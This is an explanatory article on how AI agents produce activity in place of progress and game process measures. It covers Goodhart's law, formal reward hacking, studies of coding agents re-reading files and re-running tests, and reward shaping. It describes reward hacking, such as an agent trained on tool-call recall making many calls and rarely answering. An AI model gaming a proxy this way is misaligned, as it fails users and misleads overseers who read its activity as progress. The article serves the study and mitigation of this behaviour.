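# Activity in place of progress: how AI agents game process measures

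## Activity, progress and the measures that confuse them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses a computer to work on a task over many steps. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives the usual short definition of agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to complete real-world tasks. A coding agent, for instance, reads a bug description, searches the source files, changes some lines, runs the project's tests and submits the result.

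The model only produces text. When it needs a file or a test result, it writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the output to the model as more text. The full record of a run is its trajectory, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also calls a "transcript" or "trace". Anthropic's definition includes the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results.

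Agents can fill a trajectory with actions that do not advance the task. They re-read unchanged files and re-run tests on code they have not touched. The run looks busy to someone who counts the actions, and training that rewards the actions will tend to produce more of them.

That last effect comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model from scores. The model attempts a task many times. A reward function scores each attempt, or each step in it, and the training program makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely before the model tries again. The model's policy is the probability it gives each action in each situation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes optimisation as a search through candidate policies that tends to move towards those with higher reward. Only the reward guides this search. In a boat-racing game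 that the paper cites, the boat spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course.

### What counts as progress

Activity is everything an agent does in a run, useful or not, including reads, searches, edits, tests and messages. Progress is a change in the state of the work, or in what the agent knows, that brings completion nearer. New information counts as progress if it could alter a later choice, even if it doesn't. For example, a test that passes as expected doesn't change the agent's plan, but a failure would have sent the agent back to the code.

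Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, turn a similar idea into a rule for test runs. They split each trajectory at every patch, or change to the code, because a new patch may justify running the tests again, while repeating the same tests between patches only checks the same code. Within each segment, they treat the last run of a given set of tests as possibly relevant to a decision and count earlier runs of that set as needless repetition.

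Flaky tests are a problem for this rule. They sometimes pass and sometimes fail on identical code, depending on things like timing or a network connection. Suppose a test always fails while the bug is present and fails one time in five on correct code, and the agent's patch is as likely to be right as wrong. After one failure, the chance that the bug is still there is 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%. A second failure raises it to 96% and a third to 99%, while a single pass would show that the bug is gone. So a second run can easily change what the agent should do next, but a tenth hardly can. An ordinary test gives the same result each time, so even a second run adds no information.

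Re-reading a file can also be useful. A language model works from its context, the text that it can take in at once, and in a long run the surrounding program may cut or summarise older text to make room. A file that the agent read at step 5 may be gone from the context by step 60, and reading it again restores the missing text. Hu and colleagues describe a related case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its subagents explore the code and return summaries to the main agent, which may later open a file that a subagent has read but it has not. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler open-source agent, editing commands can fail silently, so the agent re-reads the file to check whether the edit went in.

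The detector that Hu and colleagues built flags a retrieval if an earlier one in the same trajectory returned all of its content. It doesn't check whether the model still had that content in its context, so it will flag some re-reads that the agent had good reason to make. Even an exact repetition can be progress, and judging whether it is requires knowing what the agent had to work with at that moment.

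### Counting actions and counting steps

Judging every action in this way takes a long time, and people who run many agents want a number. An outcome measure scores the result, for example by running hidden tests on the finished code. A process measure scores how the agent worked, such as how many actions it took, in what order, or how well a grader rated them. OpenAI's *Trace grading* documents a commercial tool for process measurement, in which developers write a grader and run it over their agents' recorded traces. OpenAI argues that traces help explain why an agent succeeds or fails, which a score on the final result does not. This advantage makes process measures unlikely to go away.

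A small example shows how far two process measures can disagree. Take a defined process, meaning a stated set of steps with an allowed order and an end point: read, edit, test, submit. The agent may repeat the reading as often as it likes before it edits. Three runs leave these logs:

| Log | Recorded run | Actions | Steps of the process completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | read, read, edit, test, submit | 5 | 4 of 4 |
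| B | read, then a stop | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| C | sixteen reads, then a stop | 16 | 1 of 4 |

C ranks first by number of actions, with more than three times as many as A, the only run that finished. A ranks first by steps completed, with B and C tied behind it, because repeating a read doesn't complete another step. Dividing steps completed by actions to measure efficiency ranks B first, with a perfect ratio of 1, and so rewards the agent for giving up early.

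The count of steps is the better of these measures, but it has gaps. A wrong edit completes the edit step as well as a right one, so a run like A can score 4 of 4 and leave the bug in place. The tie between B and C may also be unfair, because if the sixteen reads covered sixteen different files, the agent in C may have learned where the bug is. The process allows repeated reading, so no single action in C breaks a rule, and the run's only fault is that it never reaches the end. This matters for conformance, the degree to which a recorded run fits a defined process.

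### Goodhart's law

The number of actions or steps an agent takes is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal. The general warning about proxies dates from a 1975 paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart, later reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which published the paper in a conference volume, lists it as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The paper was about the trouble UK authorities had had since 1971 with a new approach to monetary control. Goodhart claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the monetary case, according to a reference book quoted by McIntyre (2000), this happens because financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets.

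Most people now know Goodhart's law in a broader wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), where the wording appears, is about audits of British universities and draws on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a classroom example similar to the problem with agents. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions they ask. Students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning.

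Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimising on a metric M can break its relation to a goal G. They imagine a regulator who wants a high value of G but has to act on M, and who accepts only the cases where M reaches a threshold. Suppose, for example, that M is the number of tests run, G is a fixed bug, and a company favours the agent runs with the highest counts.

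Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant of Goodhart's law. The metric is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest values of the metric also selects for noise. Runs with many tests may well be more careful on average, but the count also goes up when the test runner crashes and the agent has to restart it. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a run whose count is two units above average is, on average, only one unit above average in quality. Choosing runs by their count still helps, but quality rises by less than the count does. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

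Extremal Goodhart concerns values of a measure outside the range in which its relation to the goal was observed. Suppose that among runs that execute between one and ten tests, those with more tests also produce more fixes. A run that executes three hundred tests is probably stuck in a loop, and the earlier relation can't be used to predict its fixes because a different process produces the extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant also allow for a simpler version, in which the relation was always an approximation, like a straight line through the early part of a curve that later flattens.

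In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Careful work may lead to both more test runs and more fixes, even if the tests don't cause the fixes. If a manager then installs a script that runs the whole test suite twenty times after each edit, the number of test runs rises but the work is no more careful. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher altering grades.

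Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with a different goal. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A coding agent whose training rewards it for each test could split one test into forty trivial ones, or run a passing test repeatedly. Here, "goal" need only mean that training has pushed the policy towards a higher count. Noise, extreme values and a manager's script can each ruin the count as a measure even if the agent behaves exactly as it did before anyone looked at the count.

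### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues asked what conditions a proxy must meet so that optimising it never goes wrong in this way. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, under either the true reward or the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that J_true(π) > J_true(π′) while J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′). If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The number of tests run is a hackable proxy, because π might fix the bug after two test runs while π′ runs fifty and edits nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose by chance, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy that chooses by chance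 has an expected reward that averages over its possible choices, so a small chance of a high proxy score can break a tie. Suppose two policies each run ten tests and only one fixes the bug, so that they tie on the proxy. If the failing policy is then given a one-in-a-hundred chance of running a hundred more tests, its expected count rises to eleven, and the proxy ranks it above the policy that fixes the bug.

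The authors call this definition arguably too strict. A proxy fails it if some elaborate policy would score badly on the proxy and do great good, even though training on the proxy would hardly ever find such a policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Within a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. In their example of a robot that cleans three equally valuable rooms, rewarding it for two particular rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because the proxy then ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two together.

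*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines a hackable proxy relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. The count of tests is probably hackable under this definition too. Among ordinary coding agents, more testing may go with more fixes, but an agent that maximized the count would spend the whole run on tests and never edit the code, so it would fix fewer bugs than ordinary agents do.

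### Where empty activity comes from

When a log shows a lot of activity and no progress, the agent is often stuck or short of information rather than gaming a measure. Hu and colleagues found three common causes of repeated test runs. In the first, agents don't know the right test runner or configuration for a project, so the same command keeps failing. In the second, the output is truncated or ambiguous, and agents run the test again to recover it. In the third, agents repeat the same diagnosis in long stretches of reasoning without changing the patch, although they already have enough evidence to act. All three can happen without a reward for running tests. Recovering truncated output even counts as progress if the agent can use what the second run returns.

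Training can also select for this behaviour. If the reward rises with each search or each well-graded step, policies that take more of those steps score higher. Training then makes the steps more frequent whether or not they help, and the agent can end up repeating them in a loop.

Sometimes people direct agents to produce the activity. An employee whose manager looks at how much staff use AI can have an agent summarise documents that nobody will read. The agent may do that job well, but the employee, not the agent, is gaming the measure, much as the students do in Manheim's classroom.

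Here, an agent games a proxy when training has selected a behaviour because it raises the proxy, without serving the goal the proxy stands for. The term does not imply intent. A stuck agent's re-runs may also raise a count of its activity, but they are not gaming, because the agent would make them even if nobody were counting.

These cases can look identical in the logs, so telling them apart requires changing something and seeing whether the behaviour stops. An agent that lacks the right test command should stop repeating the wrong one once somebody supplies it, whereas a policy that earned reward for repetition may well carry on until further training changes it. The first case can also lead to the second, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens actions that the model already tries, and a stuck agent tries many re-runs.

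## Coding agents that re-read files and re-run tests

Agents produce some empty activity even when nobody rewards it, and the amount is a useful baseline for cases where somebody does. Hu and colleagues at Purdue University measured this activity in 1,200 trajectories, with four agent configurations each attempting the same 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if its patch passes the tests for that issue.

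One configuration ran Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 for the subagents. The other three ran Mini-SWE-Agent, which works through plain shell commands, with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus. Sonnet 4.6 appears in both frameworks, so the comparison gives some idea of how much depends on the model and how much on the software around it.

### Detecting repeated work

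The most common of the three behaviours that Hu and colleagues looked for is subsumed retrieval, in which an agent rereads code it has already retrieved. Their rule flags a retrieval of at least five non-empty lines if the output of an earlier retrieval covers all of it. Partial overlap doesn't count, so an agent that reads lines 1 to 100 and then lines 50 to 150 isn't flagged. Counting any overlap between tool outputs in the same run catches much more. *TraceLite* (2026), a paper on shortening the text that coding agents carry along, reports such overlap for 41.75% of tool outputs from GPT-5.6-Luna in Mini-SWE-Agent.

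In similar script generation, the agent writes almost the same script again when it could have edited the old one. The rule compares scripts of at least five lines, ignoring blank lines and comments, and divides the number of lines two scripts share by the number of distinct lines across both. It flags the later script if the result is at least 0.60. For example, two 20-line scripts that share 15 lines have 25 distinct lines between them, which gives exactly 0.60. Hu and colleagues chose this threshold after inspecting 20 pairs per configuration, because lower values often matched scripts that shared only generic scaffolding.

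The test re-execution rule flags all but the last run of the same tests between two patches. Runs count as the same even if their options or output filters differ. So an agent that reruns a test to search the output for an error message gets a flag, although it may learn something new from the second run.

Hu and colleagues calculate the cost of a flagged action by counting the tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill for model use) in its reasoning, command and output. They add the cost of carrying that text into later requests, because the model processes its context again at every step. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that input tokens dominate the cost of agentic coding even with caching, which lowers the price of text the model has already processed.

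In the following table, the last four columns give the average share of a task's cost.

| Configuration | Tasks affected | Flagged actions per task | Repeated retrieval | Similar scripts | Repeated tests | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.00% | 4.67 | 5.01% | 1.02% | 0.83% | 6.86% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.33% | 8.50 | 8.42% | 9.57% | 3.17% | 21.16% |
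| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | 98.00% | 14.72 | 7.88% | 8.85% | 5.39% | 22.12% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 96.67% | 11.68 | 11.41% | 7.91% | 3.43% | 22.75% |

The two configurations with Sonnet 4.6 solved about the same share of tasks (77% and 74%) at about the same price (52 and 55 cents per task), but flagged actions made up three times as large a share of the cost in Mini-SWE-Agent as in Claude Code. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Claude Code's tools and built-in instructions. For example, its system prompt tells the agent never to create files unless they are absolutely necessary, and Claude Code created 0.21 draft files per task, against 2.72 to 7.07 in Mini-SWE-Agent. They found no built-in instruction against repeating tests, and Claude Code repeated them almost as often, with 2.09 flagged runs per task against 2.51 for the same model in Mini-SWE-Agent.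 The comparison is imperfect because Haiku does part of the work in Claude Code.

### A successful run with all three behaviours

The task Django-13158 involves a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Calling `none()` on a database query should return an empty result, but it didn't for queries that combine several others. In a run that passed, Claude Code sent a subagent to explore the code, read more of it, applied a patch, and tested the patch with its own scripts and Django's tests.

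The main agent read 20 lines of one file and 85 lines of another that the subagent had already retrieved, which accounted for 6.96% of the run's cost. Another 7.10% went to four inline scripts that it wrote to reproduce the bug. The scripts were 23 to 29 lines long and had 21 lines in common. The agent had a reason for each new script. One dealt with a missing database table, and another replaced a call that Django rejects on combined queries. The agent learned from each failure and wasted money on the scripts only by repeating the shared lines.

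Re-running the test was less useful. The agent tried to run `test_qs_combinators` eight times through Django's general test command, which failed each time because it couldn't find the module containing the test. A count of test commands would have risen by eight before the test had run once. The agent then inspected how Django organises its tests, found the project's own test runner and passed all 31 tests. The repeated attempts accounted for 3.19% of the cost. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 17.25%, about two and a half times the average for Claude Code.

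### Why agents repeat themselves

In Claude Code, 50.15% of repeated retrievals were of code that a subagent had already read but only summarised for the main agent.

In Mini-SWE-Agent, more of them came from editing, since its editing commands can fail silently. On Django-13158, Mini-SWE-Agent with Qwen-3.5 Plus made an edit at step 40 that failed silently. At step 41 it reread the lines, found them unchanged, and then wrote a script that applied the patch. The rule flags step 41 because a read at step 29 had covered the same lines, but the second read was progress because it revealed the failed edit and changed what the agent did next. The cost shares in the table therefore include some useful work.

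Some re-reading also comes from the way tools print files. The shell command `cat` prints a file without line numbers, so agents often read a whole file and then go back for the part they want to edit. On a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the agent printed a 2,243-line file and soon re-read passages of 74, 79 and 47 lines from it. This pattern was rarer in Claude Code, whose reading tool numbers the lines.

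Long debugging loops mattered most for MiniMax-M3, whose runs averaged 78 steps, compared with 30 to 58 for the other configurations. More than half of its repeated retrievals came at least ten steps after the original. On a task from Matplotlib, a plotting library, it read a passage at step 22 and returned to part of it at step 194. In the ten steps before it returned, it had run the same test six times while repeatedly reversing its reasoning.

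Agents sometimes repeat tests because they don't know the test setup, as in Django-13158, or because they lose output. MiniMax-M3 lost output on a task from the algebra library SymPy. It ran one test eight times within nine steps, with different filters on the output, because none of the filtered versions showed the error clearly. The error came from the Python version and was unrelated to the patch.

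Agents also stall when the test results are already clear. On Django-11141, Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 applied a patch at step 66, after which a single test failed because it checked the old behaviour that the issue asked to remove. The right solution was to update the test. The agent considered this but went back and forth over whether the instructions allowed it, which rerunning tests could not settle. It applied no further patches, and ran one group of tests 22 times and a single test 18 times until its step budget ran out and the task failed.

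Hu and colleagues don't say how often each cause occurs, but they report that 48% to 73% of the repeated test runs came directly after the previous run of the same test. They think wrong commands and lost output explain this pattern better than stalling does.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of missing information more directly, using a different agent. The agent ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, on CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks need many tool calls. The researchers took 300 histories that the agent had shortened by summarising, each ending just before the model chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the latest completed tool call and its output, and one without. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

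Missing information can cause repetition, but supplying it doesn't always stop it. Chen and colleagues found that 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a repeated call with the same output even when the model had its full history. Summarising the history raised this to 57.3%, and summaries that kept an explicit record of past actions hardly helped, as 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still contained such a call. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context, so a small model apparently often fails to use the record it has.

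### Remedies

Hu and colleagues tried three remedies on 200 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on 100 from SWE-bench Pro, which has larger projects in several programming languages. Each remedy had eight trials, one for each combination of four configurations and two benchmarks. They ran the unmodified agents three times to see how much cost varies by chance, and counted a change as robust only if it clearly exceeded that variation.

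Seven general rules, which the researchers wrote themselves and put into the agents' instructions, worked best. Some of the rules read like advice to a junior programmer:

- say what you expect to find before you open a file;
- find out how the project runs its tests;
- save test output to a file and search the file, and don't run the test again unless the code has changed;
- when repeated actions bring no new evidence, stop and try something different.

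Cost fell robustly in six of the eight trials, by 7.88% to 41.73%. Pass rates barely changed, and the only robust drop was 1.5 percentage points for Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified.

The largest saving, for Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6, was about twice the share of cost that flagged actions had taken in the original 300 tasks. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an action also shortens the context for every later step and removes the reasoning that would have followed its result. Some of the savings may also have little to do with the three behaviours, since one rule tells the agent not to overwrite whole files when making a small change.

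Rules that the agents' own models wrote after analysing earlier runs had less effect. They robustly lowered cost in three trials, by at most 22.32%. Spreading the cost of producing the rules over the 300 test tasks cancels most of this saving, but that cost would matter less over thousands of tasks.

The third remedy was CodeGraph, an index that lets an agent look up a function by name without searching through files. In Claude Code, it cut repeated retrievals by 84% on SWE-bench Verified and 76% on SWE-bench Pro, but cost rose by 8.30% and 12.19% respectively, and only the second increase exceeds chance variation. Each query returned 8 to 17 times as much text as an ordinary retrieval. Claude Code also stopped using its subagents, so about the same amount of text went through a model that costs three times as much per token. Over all eight trials, CodeGraph never lowered the cost robustly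 and raised it in four, by up to 28.14%. The number of repeated retrievals is also a proxy, and judging CodeGraph by it in Claude Code would have wrongly suggested that it saved money.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, built Ledger, a program that tracks what an agent has read, changed and tried, and adds a short overview to each prompt. If the agent asks for an unchanged file whose text is still in its context, Ledger points it to the earlier output. If the agent repeats a test without making an edit in between, the test still runs, but Ledger adds a note that the run may be redundant.

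On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Mini-SWE-Agent running GPT-5 mini solved 56.2% without Ledger and 64.2% with it. When the agent ran MiniMax M2.5, Ledger raised the share from 75.8% to 81.0%. It also cut costs by 28.9% and 31.8%, respectively. Because the models stayed the same, this is good evidence that the repetition had been hindering the work. When Wang and colleagues tested Ledger's two parts separately, the checks on proposed commands produced most of the additional fixes, while the overview mainly saved money.

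### Long runs and failure

If repetition goes with being stuck, failed runs should be longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on two parts of the SWE-bench benchmark, Verified and Lite. Failed runs were longer on average in all six comparisons, by between 12.6% and 82.5%. Counting each thought, action and result as a separate step, the smallest difference was for SWE-agent on Lite, which averaged 158 steps in successful runs and 178 in failed ones. The largest was for OpenHands on Verified, which averaged 54 and 99. However, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) found that AutoCodeRover's successful and failed runs had similar average lengths, though the failed ones varied more.

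Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference, since harder issues are likely to take more steps and fail more often. It is also unclear what the extra steps contain. Wang and colleagues point out that 72% to 81% of failed runs on SWE-bench Lite had already identified the right file, and conclude that the agents spent the extra effort repeating earlier work. On SWE-bench Verified, however, only 59% to 67% of failed runs changed the right files. Majgaonkar and colleagues also didn't count repeated actions. In one of their case studies, OpenHands misdiagnosed a bug in SymPy and kept adding code to deal with errors its own changes had caused, which makes a run longer without repeating anything.

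*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated steps in text games played by Jev, a fast model that picks an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. A step counts as repeated if the agent takes the same action in the same observed situation for at least the third time. In failed tasks, repeated steps made up 47.63% of all steps in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, 77.46% in a cooking game and 87.87% in MapReader, a navigation game. In one chore, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave, and had not finished by the 100-step limit.

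These figures are for Jev acting alone, and coding agents that reason in text may well do better. The share of repeats also depends on the step limit, because a stuck run keeps repeating itself until it reaches the limit, so a higher limit would have produced a higher share. Still, repetition was strongly linked to failure. In MapReader, Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it repeated nothing and only 3 of the 64 in which it repeated something. A missing record can't explain these loops, because Jev had its full history and a table of confirmed facts.

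Preventing the repeats helped only partly, because an agent that stops repeating itself still has to find a better action. When Yu and colleagues made Jev take its next-best action in place of a repeat, the number of repeated steps in MapReader fell from 5,462 to 42, but the success rate rose only from 39% to 62%. In another version, a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took over for two actions whenever Jev was about to repeat itself. That version left 282 repeated steps but solved 97% of the tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid its own loops, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same method raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by seven percentage points.

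### Repetition without a reward

Hu and colleagues graded their agents on the finished patches, not on activity. They also limited cost and, in Mini-SWE-Agent, steps, so needless actions could only hurt. Most of the causes they identified are gaps in information, and many of these come from the surrounding software, such as summaries that leave out the code or edits that fail silently. This behavior is not gaming by the definition used here, but it would still distort a measure of activity. If failed runs are usually longer, a manager who ranks runs by number of steps will tend to put the failures at the top.

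Earlier training may still have contributed. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning trapped agents in repetitive reasoning. Hu and colleagues did not test for this, but their rules come closest to a test because they tell the agent to find the right test command and keep the output. With these rules, repeated test runs became less frequent in six of the eight trials, by 5% to 39%, and more frequent in the other two. But the counts of the three behaviours vary by about 16% on average between runs of the same setup, so the smaller changes are weak evidence. Even a clear drop wouldn't rule out training as a cause, since instructions can also suppress a trained habit. A better experiment would run the same model from before and after reinforcement learning, in the same framework and on the same tasks, and compare how often each version repeats itself.

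## Paying an agent for each step or tool call

Reinforcement learning can make an agent repeat itself, even when it has all the information it needs, if the agent is rewarded for intermediate steps. Designers add these rewards because many tasks otherwise give one only at the end, which an untrained agent acting more or less at random may never reach. All its attempts then score the same, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. The usual remedy is to add small rewards for partial progress, which is called shaping.

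*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early example of shaping going wrong. The agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, which is hard because it has to balance and find its way at the same time. In one version of the reward, the agent earned a reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles.

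Suppose, for example, that the goal is 100 metres away, each metre gained earns one point, and arrival earns 500. Riding straight to the goal earns 600 points. Riding in a circle that takes the bicycle 20 metres closer and back earns 20 points per lap, so after 31 laps the agent has 620 points and is back where it started.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to pay for progress without this effect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

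F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus to a task's reward does not change the best policy.

To see how it works, set γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. Riding from 100 metres to 80 metres raises the potential from −100 to −80 and earns 20 points. Riding back costs 20 points, so a lap earns nothing, and neither do 31 laps. The same happens on any route, because the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

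[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Only the start and end states matter, and in a closed loop they are the same. By contrast, with a plain bonus of one point per step and γ = 1, a four-step loop earns 4 points, a thousand such loops earn 4,000, and the total has no limit. A smaller γ sets a limit, but it may be too high to help. With γ = 0.99, endless steps are worth 100 points in total, so an agent would still prefer them to finishing a task worth 50.

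Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus of a different form that depends on states and actions changes the best policy in at least one task. A designer who rewards each step therefore needs to know something about the task to be sure that the reward won't change the best policy. Even with a potential-based bonus, if a step limit cuts runs off, all final states must have the same potential. Otherwise, the agent can gain by stopping in a state that only looks nearly finished.

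For a coding agent, the potential could be the number of passing tests. Re-reading an unchanged file would earn nothing, and breaking a test and repairing it would earn nothing overall. But finding the faulty line would also earn nothing, although it is often most of the work. A good potential for this kind of progress is hard to define, while tool calls are easy to count, so developers often reward tool calls.

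### Rewarding the right calls

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer chemistry questions with tools such as database lookups and molar-mass calculators. One question asks for a compound's identifier in the database PubChem and then for its molecular weight. The agent has to look up the identifier first, because the tool that returns the weight needs it as input. Each question comes with a list of the correct calls, 3.15 on average, so a program can score the agent's calls without a judge.

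There are two obvious ways to score them. Recall is the share of the listed calls that the agent made. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that are on the list. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are high. For a question with three listed calls, the scores look like this:

| Run | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
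| Three correct calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two correct calls and a wrong one | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Three correct calls and fifteen others | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

A reward for recall gives the run with eighteen calls a perfect score. An agent that isn't sure which call is right gets the most reward by trying everything.

Dariani and colleagues tested this by training Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, for 100 steps under four rewards. They skipped the usual warm-up on worked examples so that only the reward would shape the model's behaviour.

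| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Runs that used up the budget without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| F1 of tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| F1 of calls | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| F1 of tool names, plus values in the answer | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0.0% |

With the recall reward, the agent used 98.25% of the listed tools, more than with any other reward, but precision was only 19.70%. Users would have got almost nothing from the agent, since 97% of runs ended without an answer. The reward depended only on the calls, and answering ends a run, so one more call was always at least as good as an answer. A reward based on the F1 of calls also ignores the answer, but an extra call lowers the score, so the agent does best to stop once it has made the listed calls. Recall of tools fell to 89.98% under that reward, a small loss that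 was worth accepting because runs finished.

The figure of 18.33 calls is odd because Dariani and colleagues give the agent a budget of 16. They describe this budget as both 16 turns and 16 calls, so an agent that made several calls in one turn could have exceeded 16. But their other results imply a lower total. A recall of 98.25% means about 3.09 correct calls per question, and if these are 19.70% of all calls, the total is about 15.7. The higher count may include malformed calls that the scoring ignored, though Dariani and colleagues don't explain the difference. Either way, the agent made at least five times as many calls as it needed. The share of repeats also needs a caveat because it counts every further call to the same tool, even one about a different compound.

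The F1 of tool names has a loophole that the agent didn't exploit. The score depends only on which tools the agent used, so calling one of them ten times doesn't lower it. Repeated calls don't raise it either, so the reward didn't favour them. Under the recall reward, by contrast, a second call to the same tool with a different input might match another item on the list. The unused loophole is a small example of Skalse and colleagues' point that training on a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lead to hacking.

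Precision also penalises some useful repeats. If a call fails because of a mistyped input and the agent corrects it, the agent has made two calls where the list contains one. With three listed calls, such a run has an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.67 if the agent leaves the error uncorrected, so repairing it still raises the score. The trained models did repair failed calls, which they couldn't have learned from the worked examples, because those contained only calls that succeed.

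Stopping the excess calls didn't guarantee better answers. In their main experiments, Dariani and colleagues followed the warm-up with training that used the F1 of calls as the reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, this second stage raised the F1 of tool names from 94.75 to 95.93, but the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. The drop amounts to 11 of 200 questions, and two other models improved by about three points, so chance may explain it. But the reward didn't depend on the answer, so it wouldn't have corrected such a decline.

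One fix is to include the answer in the reward. Dariani and colleagues did this, but their scoring method added noise. Their program checked answers for the exact values the tools had returned. Only 57% of the numbers in the answers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so the agent often lost reward just for rounding. Training was less stable with this reward than with the other two that had a precision term.

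### Caps and call budgets

A precision term requires a list of correct calls, which most tasks don't have. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) reward the number of calls instead. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, and its first programs often failed because they didn't import a module or print the result. They rewarded tool calls because the model otherwise soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text alone.

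A bonus of constant weight solved this problem at first, and the model learned to use the interpreter. But it kept adding turns until they filled its context and it could no longer submit an answer, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Qin and colleagues give the agent a bonus of min(1, 0.1n), where n is the number of turns with a valid tool call, so the bonus stops growing after ten such turns. It is added to a score of 1 for a solved task or −1 for a failed one. Without the cap, a failed run with 30 such turns would total 2 points, more than the 1.5 for a solved task with five. With the cap, a failed run can total at most 0, which is less than any solved task scores.

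The cap doesn't remove the incentive entirely. Qin and colleagues mostly train with methods that compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen those with above-average rewards. If every attempt at a hard task fails, they all get the same −1, so training strengthens the ones with more calls. The agent therefore still learns to make more calls, up to ten. So it makes sense that Qin and colleagues also fade the bonus out, lowering its weight from 1 to 0 over the first 200 training steps.

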